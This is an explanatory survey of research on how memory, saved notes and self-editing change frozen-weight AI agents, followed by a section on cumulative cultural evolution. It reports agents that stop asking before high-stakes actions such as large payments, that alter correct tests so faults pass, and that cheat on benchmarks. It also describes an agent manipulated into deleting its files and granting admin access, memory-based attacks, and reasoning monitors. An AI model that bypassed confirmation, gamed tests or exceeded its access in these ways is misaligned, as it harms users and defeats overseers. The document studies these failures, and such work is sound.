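Human annotators examined cases in which adding memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most fitted the explanation, because the memory had supplied either a general procedure or an action that was dangerous only in the new setting. In other cases, the memory had mainly helped the agent produce a plan in the right format. These made up at most 17% of cases for any model on BrowserART, but 39% for Claude on SafeAgentBench. Here the agent had seemed safe partly because it couldn't complete the task, so the memory made it more capable but not necessarily less cautious.

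Longer prompts can also make models perform worse, whatever the added text says. To test for this, the researchers removed the memories and had GPT-4o pad the standing instructions to the same average length. These are the attack success rates on BrowserART, this time with ReasoningBank:

| Model | No memory | With memories | Padding of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
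| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Padding had almost no effect, and on SafeAgentBench it made two of the five models slightly safer, so length can't explain most of the rise. This control doesn't show whether advice about acting caused the rise or whether any text presented as useful past experience would do the same. Memories of refusals suggest that the advice matters, because they came in the same form and made agents more cautious.

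Retrieving more memories also made agents less safe, although each memory was individually harmless. The agents normally retrieved three. In the simulated home, Qwen3-14B was consistently less safe with seven or nine memories than with one or three, and GPT-4o showed a similar pattern on the web tasks. An owner who increases the number of memories retrieved to improve an agent's work could therefore make it less cautious, even if the stored memories stay the same.

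Harmless examples don't always have this effect. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) describes prompts containing a fixed number of examples in which a model had obeyed harmful requests. Adding examples of harmless help made Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B less likely to obey a new harmful request, but made GPT-OSS-20B slightly more likely to. The examples were sample exchanges, not an agent's saved procedures, but the results suggest that the direction of the effect depends on the model.

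### Do newer models lose caution too?

The models in both studies are now old. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer Claude models and GPT-5.6. The agents first did small chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "Go ahead, no need to check with me." The agent then wrote a note for future sessions.

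In a fresh session, the agent faced one of 200 simulated high-stakes tasks. If it looked into the task, it would find a reason to ask the user before acting. In one task, a payment run of about $1.2 million was going to an unverified account. The system prompt told the agent to be careful with risky or irreversible actions. The table shows how often each Claude model acted without asking.

| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | The agent's own note |
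|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

The user had waived confirmation for one small chore, but the notes often turned this into a standing rule. Across the five models, an AI judge rated 93% of the notes as broader than the user's instruction. When a note did more harm than the transcript, much of the harm came from the rewriting, as with the summaries of the preference about phone calls.

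A second experiment gave agents no permission to skip anything. In ten sessions, agents correctly updated software tests that had gone out of date. They then faced cases where the test was right and the code was broken, such as a permission check that gave an unknown user an administrator's rights. The right response was to leave the test failing and report the problem. In 82% of cases, Sonnet 5 with its own notes instead altered the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3% without memory and 1% with transcripts. With notes, GPT-5.6's rate rose from 36% to 96%.

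Fable 5 shows the least loss of safety behaviour. It hid the fault in 5% of cases with notes and none without, although a safety filter ended many of its sessions early. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, Fable 5 cheated in 18% of runs without notes and 19% with them. But excluding runs that hit the message limit, the rate rose from 22% to 34%. Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74% across all runs, so a newer model isn't reliably safer with a memory.

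These figures don't estimate how often such failures happen in practice. Liang and colleagues chose tasks to which the notes shouldn't apply, and they loaded the relevant note every time, whereas a real agent might not retrieve it. The test-repair results also come from only six sequences of sessions per model.

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) object that the earlier study by Shao and colleagues didn't trace particular failures to particular changes the agents had made to themselves. In their own study, they paired each agent that could edit its own files with one that couldn't, using Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked for a fictional person whose email, calendar and finances they could read.

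A program then searched for task sequences in which only the self-editing agent failed. In the sequences it found, that agent failed 316 of 720 safety tests and its partner failed none, because the search was looking for tests that the partner passed. Across all the candidate tests the program tried, which give a fairer comparison, the self-editing agents failed 32% of 3,435 tests and their partners failed 24%. Even these rates come from a search for failures, but the gap is good evidence that self-editing can make newer models less safe.

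In the selected sequences, agents that edited their tools and skills failed most often, at 56%, compared with 39% for instruction files and 37% for memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on specific request. In a later session, an agent could use that tool and leak the details without any unsafe reasoning.

### Remedies and what they cost

*MemEvoBench* (2026) found that attack success fell substantially without the memory, but deleting it also removes whatever the agent has learned. Shao and colleagues instead told SE-Agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it must decide for itself. Refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering 12.5 of the 45 percentage points lost, and attack success fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. The agent still fixed 60% of the bug reports. In the 40 hand-built cases, the same approach cut unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4% on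 average.

A similar instruction did less for the AFlow workflow. Telling the model to avoid unsafe answers when it chose among the three attempts raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%. Someone also had to find the weak step first, and another search might produce a workflow with a different weak step.

If agents become less safe because they save too few refusals, saving more should help. Zhao and colleagues had agents gather experience from 50 harmful tasks as well as the harmless ones, and controlled what they stored from the harmful tasks. Storing only refusals largely prevented the rise in attack success, while storing only successful completions of harmful tasks made the agents even less safe.

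The stored refusals also made agents refuse or fail more harmless tasks, a problem known as over-refusal. For example, if the invoice agent saves a note that it refused to delete records during an audit, it might retrieve that note when the owner asks it to clear out duplicates, and refuse a routine job. In the simulated home, a mixture of refusals and completions gave intermediate results. Agents completed more harmless tasks than with refusals alone, but had less protection. The researchers chose by hand which memories to store, so an agent that had to judge for itself which requests were harmful might do worse.

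Das and colleagues monitored the model's written reasoning without changing its memory. Their monitor, tested on Kimi K2.5, caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures caused by edits to instruction files or memory, but only 55% of those caused by tools and skills, where the fault may be in the code.

Liang and colleagues suggest storing each permission with the task it was given for, and asking the user before taking an irreversible action based on a remembered preference, but they haven't tested either idea. Clearer notes may not be enough, because in their audit even the narrower notes led to unsafe actions in 79% of tests, compared with 86% for the broadest. A person who reviews notes before an agent saves them could therefore approve one that looks harmless but still makes the agent less safe.

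## Do persona and values drift in long-running agents with memory?

If saved notes can make an agent stop asking permission, they might also change its character. An agent's persona is its name, role and manner of speaking. Its values, judged by behaviour, are the priorities it acts on when they conflict, such as speed and caution. Persona drift and value drift are cumulative changes in each, relative to a reference version of the agent. Either can happen without the other. A bank's agent could start joking with customers but still refuse the same transfers, or stay formal but approve more of them.

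### How to measure drift

One way to measure drift is with a questionnaire. Citing earlier work, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* that models answering the questions themselves may stay in character even after their ordinary conversation has stopped matching the persona. They therefore had other models fill in the questionnaire. Their agents played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four messages, four judge models rated the latest stretch of conversation on 18 symptoms, each from 0 to 3.

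Over 1,200 conversations, no method eliminated drift, but repeating the full persona description at intervals cut its rate by 35–38%. Telling the agent which symptoms it was overplaying or underplaying cut the rate by 87%, although that advice was based on the same 18 ratings used to measure its success.

Researchers can also have a judge score an agent's replies against a general description, such as "sounds like an AI assistant". This method doesn't require a clinical scale, but the result depends more on the judge.

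With access to the weights, they can look at the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads and writes. The persona vectors that Runjin Chen and colleagues published in 2025 are directions in these activations that correspond to character traits. A common way to find such a direction is to run the model under instructions to show a trait, run it again under instructions to show the opposite, and subtract the averages:

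v = ā_trait − ā_opposite

A later activation, a, then gets a score for how far it points along v:

s = (a · v) / |v|

Because the weights are frozen, the direction v is the same in every episode, so a lasting rise in s has to come from the prompt. The assistant axis (Lu et al., 2026) is one such direction, and it separates a model's default assistant character from the other characters it can play.

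It also matters where a change is stored, because that determines whether a clone would inherit it.

| Where the change is | What removes it | Does a clone inherit it? |
|---|---|---|
| One long context | A fresh episode | No |
| Saved memories | Correcting or deleting them | Yes, if someone copies the memory store |
| An identity file that the agent edits | Restoring the file, perhaps only in part | Yes, with the workspace |

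A change in the context can still end up in the files. Shapira and colleagues describe how OpenClaw, before compressing a long context, prompts the agent to save important information. An agent whose manner has shifted could write those notes in its new manner.

### A long coding session changes the tone

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, measured drift within one context. They copied the context of a real coding session at several points, asked a model an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect later measurements. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like an AI assistant):

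drift gap = score after filler − score after the real session

One question was about the model's favourite programming language. After the filler, the model said it had no preferences, but after the coding session it chose Python.

The main test covered 23 models from ten organisations and used 12 points in a Claude Code session of 9,643 steps. On five questions about coding, 17 of the models had a gap of at least 0.30. Among the 22 models tested at every point, the gap ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither the developer nor the use of extended reasoning predicted the size of the gap. When Ding and colleagues added newer models in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none.

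All these models read a transcript that Claude had produced, so some may have picked up Claude's style. Ding and colleagues didn't test how each of the 23 models drifts in its own session.

In a larger test on 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first measured point and then declined slightly. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects changed the answers about as much as the real history did. The shift therefore looks more like a reaction to having real work in the context than a gradual change in character over thousands of steps.

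That may explain why compressing the context didn't restore the original tone. When a context fills up, a coding agent replaces much of it with a summary. Over 169 such compressions, the average gap changed by only −0.03, well within the 0.08 margin that the researchers had set in advance as too small to matter. They didn't test any explanation, but if a shuffled transcript of somebody else's work is enough to change the tone, a summary of the agent's own work could be too.

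Restating the persona worked much better. Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange of about 78 tokens, which reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and showed it how to answer with a single command. Scores rose almost to the maximum on nearly all the models. This isn't surprising, since the reminder nearly dictated the answers that the judge rewarded. On tests of whether a model kept to a required output format, a similarly structured exchange that didn't mention the persona worked just as well.

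The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the main target in the larger test, the average gap was 0.165 with the main judge, but judges from other model families disagreed even about its direction. The judges did agree on which models drifted more than others. Models continued to identify themselves as AI assistants, and Ding and colleagues say that they measured tone and expressed preferences, not a change in some underlying persona. Pushing a model's activations along one candidate direction did not recover the behavioural score.

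The change in tone had some practical effects. When told to output one command and nothing else, the four Anthropic models in the main test broke the rule more often after the coding session, and several other companies' models wrote far longer answers. Many newer models barely had this problem.

### An assigned persona gives way to the default

In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. It also said it could not message the user on Discord, the chat service they were using. The exchange followed a series of "heartbeats", scheduled prompts that tell an agent to check whether anything needs attention.

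In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) first suspected that repeated heartbeats had eroded the persona. But 46 tests with the persona in the system prompt on every turn, including an exact replay of the incident, did not reproduce the failure.

The cause was in the scaffold, which sent the persona when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. In one logged session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 between the first and second turns. The conversation history remained complete, so the context still included Paul's name and past replies, but it no longer included the standing instruction to be Paul.

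Fraile Navarro then varied how often the scaffold sent the persona and the number of heartbeats. When the scaffold sent the persona only on the first turn, 37 of 40 sessions showed at least one sign of failure, such as treating Paul as a third party. When it sent the persona on every turn, none of 20 did. Fifteen heartbeats caused no more failures than one, so the effect wasn't cumulative either. Frequent references to Paul in a conversation with a person could maintain the persona for a while without the instruction, and restoring the instruction brought the persona back in all ten sessions that tested this.

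The loss was easy to miss. If the user's message didn't mention Paul by name, all ten agents in one test replied normally, but when asked directly, all ten identified themselves as Claude. In another test, agents had resumed ordinary conversation after the user corrected them. Only 1 of 18 then spoke as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents that had the persona throughout. (These last figures use a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro revised after the coders disagreed, but the original scheme gave a similar contrast.)

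Paul's saved files had not changed. A clone would have inherited the persona exactly, then lost it in the same way if it ran on the same version of the scaffold. The agent returned to the identity that training had given the model because the persona text had stopped loading. The study covers one model and one set-up, and OpenClaw has since begun resending the persona on every turn by default.

### A user's habits leak into unrelated work

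Memories about a user can alter an agent's choices even when the agent's own persona stays the same. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* with MemDrift, a set of 105 professional tasks. In each task, the agent had to choose settings for a tool while its memory held stories from the user's private life. In one case, the agent had to merge a large product catalogue, and its memory included a story about the user liking to skim novels. This is irrelevant to the merge, but an agent influenced by it might set the validation mode to "quick" instead of "comprehensive".

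For each task, the researchers counted the critical settings that changed from a sound value to a worse one when they added the memories:

degradation rate = critical settings that got worse / all critical settings

Across eight models, the average drift rate was 0.38 to 0.83 with memories that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift, and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. These are worst-case figures, because the researchers repeatedly revised the tasks and memories to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2.

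Some of the effect came from shared words, such as "quick". To remove this overlap, Dabas and colleagues paired each set of memories with a different task. 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4.

The effect also persisted with three common memory systems that automatically selected what to store and retrieve. These systems often removed the personal context and kept only a general preference. A remark about skimming novels could become a note that the user prefers speed, which the agent would have more reason to apply at work. Rewriting had similarly broadened the permission to skip confirmation for one small chore.

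Dabas and colleagues looked for the cause in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B as it chose a setting. The memories shifted the activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to act on the trait, so a story about a thrifty holiday apparently affects the model a little like an instruction to economise.

This kind of drift is heritable, but the inherited trait is the user's. If the invoice agent's first owner hunts for bargains and someone clones the agent for a second client, the clone might choose the cheapest backup service for a business that needs a better one. An automated scan of 6,062 public tools flagged 608 as having settings that this drift could affect. Tests produced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 others. One vulnerable setting determined whether a code repository was private or public.

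*DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons models give for their advice. The questions had no single right answer, but human annotators judged that the advice shouldn't depend on who was asking. Before each question, the researchers inserted a fact about the user, such as age, occupation or disability. Another model then labelled each step of the written reasoning with a kind of value, such as preventing harm or attending to feelings, and the researchers compared the sequence of labels with the sequence produced without the fact.

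Reasoning varies a little even when the added text is meaningless, so they measured the shift relative to that ordinary variation:

d = (average shift with the fact − average shift with noise) / spread of the noise

For the measure that combines the order and mix of values, effect sizes ranged from about 0.35 to 0.98 across four models. They were largest for Qwen3-4B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and roughly half as large for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1. The final answers often remained plausible, so someone who read only those could miss the change.

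The score measures whether the reasoning differed, not whether it became worse or moved towards a particular value. A model also scores as having shifted if it mentions the same concerns in a different order, and the written reasoning may not determine the answer. Fang and colleagues placed the facts directly in the prompt, so they tested the effect of a memory after retrieval, but not the effect of memories accumulating over time.

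### Values in a society of agents

If experience gradually changed agents' values, the change should appear in agents that argue about values and remember the arguments. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created 1,238 agents from people's answers to the World Values Survey. Each agent received a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

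Each agent had about six conversations, on topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. After each one, a model summarised what had happened and how it might have affected the agent's values. Later prompts included that summary, so the agent could carry a change into later conversations.

Few did. A judge model compared each agent's first two conversations with its whole history:

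| Model | Expressed the assigned values at the start | Drifted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

These figures use the strict scoring rule; under a more lenient one, drift was 0.8% to 2.4%. Far more agents failed to adopt their assigned values than drifted from them. This failure was especially common among agents told to be persuasive, perhaps because the model produced a good argument instead of the one its character would make.

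The population as a whole still ended up far from where the researchers had placed it. They meant 10.3% of agents to have traditional and survival values, but the share finished at 18.4% with GPT-4o, 37.2% with Gemini and 39.2% with Gemma. With every model, agents with balanced positions on both scales became rarer.

Atif and colleagues measured the population's shift from the assigned values, so the shift includes every agent that never expressed them, as well as those that changed later. With Gemini, the traditional and survival group grew by 26.9 percentage points, but only 3.9% of agents drifted after their first conversations. Later drift can therefore explain only a small part of the growth, most of which probably came from how the model played its characters from the beginning. The topics may also have contributed, since a judge could easily mistake an argument about wages or unemployment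 benefits for an expression of survival values.

The low drift rates are only partly reassuring. Six conversations is a short history compared with months of daily use, and an agent that has already adopted the model's usual position has less room to drift.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

An agent can also change its persona directly by editing the file that defines it. In their two-week trial, Shapira and colleagues saw agents alter their own configuration several times, nearly always because a person had pushed them to.

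In the most drastic case, a researcher changed his display name to that of the owner of an agent called Ash and opened a new private channel with the agent. Ash had detected the same trick earlier in a shared channel, but it couldn't access that conversation from the new one. Ash followed his instructions to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, change its name, and give him administrative access.

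In another case, Ash agreed to help a researcher write a "constitution" for its Discord server and saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, added "holidays" with special rules. On one of them, Ash tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked. Edits to the document could change Ash's behaviour without changing the saved link. Any clone with the same memory would have followed the same document, so comparing its files with Ash's would not have revealed the change.

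Ash resisted some changes. After it named researchers in a public post without their consent, one of them used its apparent guilt to get it to delete their names from its memory and promise to leave the server. But it refused to delete its whole memory file, and one message from its owner made it stay.

In a less heavily prompted case, an agent called Doug warned another, Mira, that a researcher's requests looked like an attempt to manipulate them. Mira agreed to stop carrying out such requests. Mira's policy became more cautious, but Shapira and colleagues don't show that Mira saved the change. These are all case studies, so they show what can happen but not how often.

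People have also blamed agents' behaviour on self-editing without direct evidence. In 2026, an agent published an angry article about a programmer who had rejected its code. The programmer suggests in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent could have redefined its own personality, but presents this only as a plausible explanation. The person who ran the agent later shared its "soul" document, but a single copy can't show which lines the agent wrote. Settling the matter would require the earlier versions.

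*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* cites that incident as a reason for a precaution: *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes a set of OpenClaw agents that had no permission to edit their own SOUL.md files. An experiment by Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, suggests that protecting this file may not be enough. Tallam changed an agent's self-description from careful to decisive, let it build up memories, and then restored the original description. A judge model rated how strongly its answers showed the decisive style:

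| Condition | Decisive style |
|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memories | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 |

About two-thirds of the change survived ((5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68). If that result is typical, an owner who restores SOUL.md but leaves the memory unchanged will undo only part of the change.

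The test used only five tasks and one older model, GPT-4.1 mini. A more basic weakness is that users kept rewarding speed and confidence while the agent was building up its memories. Those memories might have made it more decisive even if nobody had edited its persona file, and Tallam didn't test that case. The result is good evidence that memory can override a persona file, but weaker evidence that an edit to the file has a lasting effect on memory.

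Gradual edits can also cause problems when other software relies on an agent's name. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a framework for personal agents, gives the example of a "code-reviewer" whose persona file has slowly turned it into a general assistant. The framework would keep sending it code to review, and the framework's developers have no way to detect the mismatch.

### Is any of this lasting value change?

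To show lasting value change in an experiment, an agent would have to make different choices, not only use different words. Those choices would have to appear in new episodes and across unrelated tasks, and come from the agent's own experience, not from a trait researchers planted.

None of these experiments meets all of those conditions. ContextEcho mostly measures tone, and Paul's case concerns which role the model was playing. MemDrift is more worrying because it involves real choices and saved state, but its memories were designed to cause trouble. The agent society comes closest to testing accumulated experience, and most of its agents' values changed very little after the first conversations.

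Better evidence comes from the agents that were permitted to skip one confirmation but recorded this in their notes as a standing rule, which changed their later decisions. That is a change in one habit, and nobody has shown that it extends to traits such as an agent's honesty or its concern for other people. A researcher could test for this by saving an agent's files every month, starting a fresh copy from each version, and giving all the copies the same dilemmas on subjects that its notes don't cover.

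## What does human culture on a nearly fixed genome show about frozen-weight AI?

Over the past 10,000 years, people have transformed their technology, institutions and values, while their genes have changed comparatively little. Most of that transformation came from what people learned and taught to the next generation. An AI agent's frozen weights are like the genome, and its persistent state is like culture. If culture can change a species that much, freezing a model's weights may do little to keep its agents the same.

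Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, quote an example from the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson, in which the same kind of brain lets the !Kung San live in the Kalahari desert, the Inuit in the Arctic and the Aché in the forests of Paraguay. Each way of life depends on knowledge that no one could work out alone, such as how to find water or make arrow poison.

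Some evolutionary psychologists think culture explains much less than this. They think genes contain programmes that produce different behaviours in different environments, such as desert and tundra. Similarly, two agents with the same weights might differ only because their owners give them different tasks. This question is easier to settle for agents, because a researcher can swap their files and keep the tasks the same.

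### What makes culture cumulative?

Many animals learn from one another, but few seem to build on what they learn. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared human culture to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way. Somebody invents a crude tool, others copy it, and later somebody improves the copy, so each improvement starts from the last one. Mesoudi and Thornton reduce this to four requirements:

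- An individual or group changes a behaviour or a product.
- Others acquire the change through social learning.
- The change improves performance.
- These steps repeat, so that performance keeps improving.

A clone that inherits the invoice agent's archiving rule meets the second requirement. It meets the third if the rule prevents lost files. The fourth is met only if a later agent improves the rule, perhaps by sorting the archive by supplier, and passes on the improvement. If each summary distorts a store's notes further, its culture is changing without being cumulative.

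"Performance" here means whatever the learners want or value, so cumulative culture doesn't always benefit others. For example, a lineage of bidding agents could steadily get better at lying.

Human culture usually also has inventions that depend on earlier ones, split into separate lines, recombine, gain new uses and create new needs, as cars created a need for rubber tyres. Agents already show some of these features. Voyager's programs could build on older ones, and EvoPrompt combined two parent prompts.

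Meeting the four basic requirements doesn't take much intelligence. In one experiment that Mesoudi and Thornton describe, a pigeon learned a route home and then flew it with an inexperienced partner. The researchers kept replacing the more experienced bird, and after five generations the routes were shorter than those of birds that had kept the same partner or flown alone. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reports similar improvement in simple simulated navigators.

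Sceptics reply that an animal may only be rediscovering a "latent solution", one it could have found unaided. The same worry applies to agents with identical weights, which often arrive at the same idea independently.

### How many learners does a skill need?

Henrich (2004) used the Price equation in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* to work out when a population improves or loses a skill. In his model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment.

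In the model, the learners' skills follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Its peak is α below the skill of the person they copied, and β measures how widely the learners' guesses spread. The average of such a curve is βε above its peak, where ε is about 0.577, and the best of N learners is on average β(ε + ln N) above it. If this generation's peak is at m, then:

average now = m + βε

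best now = m + β(ε + ln N)

average next = best now − α + βε

Subtracting the first line from the third gives the change in average skill:

Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

The selection term of the Price equation is β ln N, which comes from everyone copying the best person. The rest, −α + βε, is transmission bias. Skill improves if the whole sum is positive, which requires

N > e^(α/β − ε)

With α/β = 7, the threshold is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. A harder skill has a higher ratio and needs more people.

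| α/β | Learners needed | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9β | +2.5β |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9β | +0.5β |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9β | −0.5β |

If the population falls from 4,000 to 1,000, the two easier skills still improve, though more slowly, while the hardest one starts to disappear.

Henrich applied this model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Their neighbours across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At one site, the ratio of stone to bone tools rose from 3:1 to 15:1 over 3,000 years, and then bone tools vanished. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period, as the model predicts for an easier skill. Henrich estimated that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 learners for a typical skill.

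Climate is a poor alternative explanation, because the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, which is colder, had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes. Their population was at least twice as large, and they stayed in contact with groups to the north.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject both the model and the Tasmanian case. They point out that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the best expert. Population size has no effect on skill in simulations where learners copy only a parent or follow the majority. Henrich had shown that learning from parents part of the time leaves the threshold unchanged, but that result requires some learners to copy the best person.

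Vaesen and colleagues also argue that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. The points were easy to make, and Tasmanians kept weaving baskets, building bark canoes and performing long songs and dances, all of which were harder to learn.

Broader evidence is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* that, among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. But of the eight studies that Vaesen and colleagues considered adequate tests, six found no effect of population size once they allowed for other causes, such as environmental risk. The Tasmanian case therefore supports the model only weakly, although the model's arithmetic is still useful for seeing the effects of copying.

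An agent that installs a skill file copies it exactly, so α and β are both zero and the skill neither improves nor decays, however many agents there are. The threshold matters only when agents rewrite the skill in their own words. Agents with the same weights tend to make the same guesses, which makes β small. In one case, 18 out of 30 agents chose the same name for a code branch. Halving β would raise α/β from 7 to 14 and the threshold from 616 learners to about 675,000. A huge population of identical agents could therefore be worse at improving a skill than a small, varied one.

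Popular files reduce variety further. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* explains that when many learners copy one source, a population can undergo as much random drift as a much smaller one.

### How tightly does the genome hold culture?

A nearly fixed genome can still limit how culture develops. The biologist Edward O. Wilson wrote in 1978 that genes hold culture on a leash, and he developed the idea with Charles Lumsden in their 1981 book *Genes, Mind, and Culture*. They argued that inherited biases make people more likely to adopt some beliefs and practices than others, so culture can vary widely within limits.

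The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber's theory of cultural attraction describes one way this could work. People rarely repeat a story exactly. They reconstruct it and tend to change it in similar ways, so versions that began far apart converge on similar forms, called attractors. In the Price equation, this convergence is transmission bias, which needs no selection. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (Perez, Léger and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this approach with the study of gene–culture coevolution, which gives selection a larger role.

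They also ran a chain of 50 language-model agents, each of which wrote a story based on the previous agent's story. The stories changed in bursts, separated by long stretches with no change. The stories stayed similar in meaning from about generation 14 to generation 41, and the word "magic" survived almost throughout. This was a single chain, so it only illustrates what an attractor might look like. When groups of ten agents exchanged stories, the stories became more alike over ten generations. This happened fastest when every agent could read all the others' stories.

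A larger experiment measured attraction directly. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 human-written texts through 50 agents each, with several older models. They fitted a line that predicts a property of the last text, such as its length, from the same property of the original:

final = I + s × initial

The original differences survive in full if s is 1, and every chain ends in the same place if s is 0. Suppose the line for length is 240 + 0.2 × the original length. A text of 100 words ends at 260 and a text of 1,000 words ends at 440, so the difference shrinks from 900 words to 180. A text of 300 words stays at 300, which is the attractor.

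Attraction was stronger when the instructions were more open-ended, and stronger for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language) than for length. Fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights, could also move an attractor or alter its strength. This is good evidence that weights constrain how text changes as models repeatedly rewrite it.

Weights also seem to influence which norms a group adopts. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents shared a resource that could run out, such as a fishery. They could punish one another, learn from successful peers and vote on a rule written in plain language. Groups running on different models differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation.

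However, selection can evidently move text away from what a model tends to write. In the arithmetic market, rewriting alone seemed to make prompts more elaborate, but charging for tokens led to prompts that told the model to be silent.

Culture can also change the genome. Most mammals lose much of their ability to digest milk sugar after weaning, but in several populations that kept dairy animals, gene variants that preserve this ability in adults became common within a few thousand years. An AI developer can do something similar much faster by training the next model on what agents have written. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) describes a system in which models check one another's solutions, save the ones that pass and then train on them. The system's gains therefore don't show what saved text can do without changes to the weights.

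### Can agents with frozen weights build a ratchet?

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) reports the clearest test so far. Agents played in 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. In one, the agent had to set two dials to match what two lamps displayed and press two buttons in the right order, with no on-screen instructions. The layout changed after every life, so it helped to know the rules but not to memorise a route.

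In the main experiment, eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. For comparison, a single agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.96 out of 5 with no information and 4.96 when told the rules. In lives five to eight, the agents that passed notes averaged 3.77 and the single agent averaged 4.41.

The notes nearly doubled the score while the weights stayed the same, and on average the chain was still improving in its last life. That meets all four of Mesoudi and Thornton's requirements. But the chain learned more slowly than the single agent. Across six models, the chain's eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had in its second to fourth life.

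To find out why, Liu changed the arrangement one step at a time, using the ten worlds where this model's chain lost the most.

| What the next agent receives | What its writer could see | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| The record of every earlier life | – | 4.29 |
| Its own full history (the single agent) | – | 4.24 |

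Replacing the agent did not hurt performance, since a newcomer with the full record did as well as an agent that had lived through it. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When a note stated a rule correctly, the next note kept it 89% of the time, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. When a rule took several lives to work out, the early clues were lost before it was clear that they mattered.

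Theory predicts this pattern. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) describes an ideal chain in which each learner passes on how likely it considers every possibility. This chain learns as much as a single learner who saw all the evidence. A short note, however, usually passes on a conclusion without the writer's doubts about it.

Chains of people may do better. Liu cites a 2021 experiment in which people played unfamiliar video games and left messages for the next player. The chains did about as well as individuals with unlimited lives. But the games differed from Liu's worlds, and nobody has yet tested people in those worlds.

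Liu's chains also show that agents can improve without a large population. With one learner per generation, ln N is zero, so Henrich's model predicts decline unless copying loses very little. The agents improved because each one learned from its own experience as well as from the note. Henrich allows for this with simple skills, where practice can make up for poor copying. The telephone game had no feedback from practice, so nothing corrected the changes made in copying.

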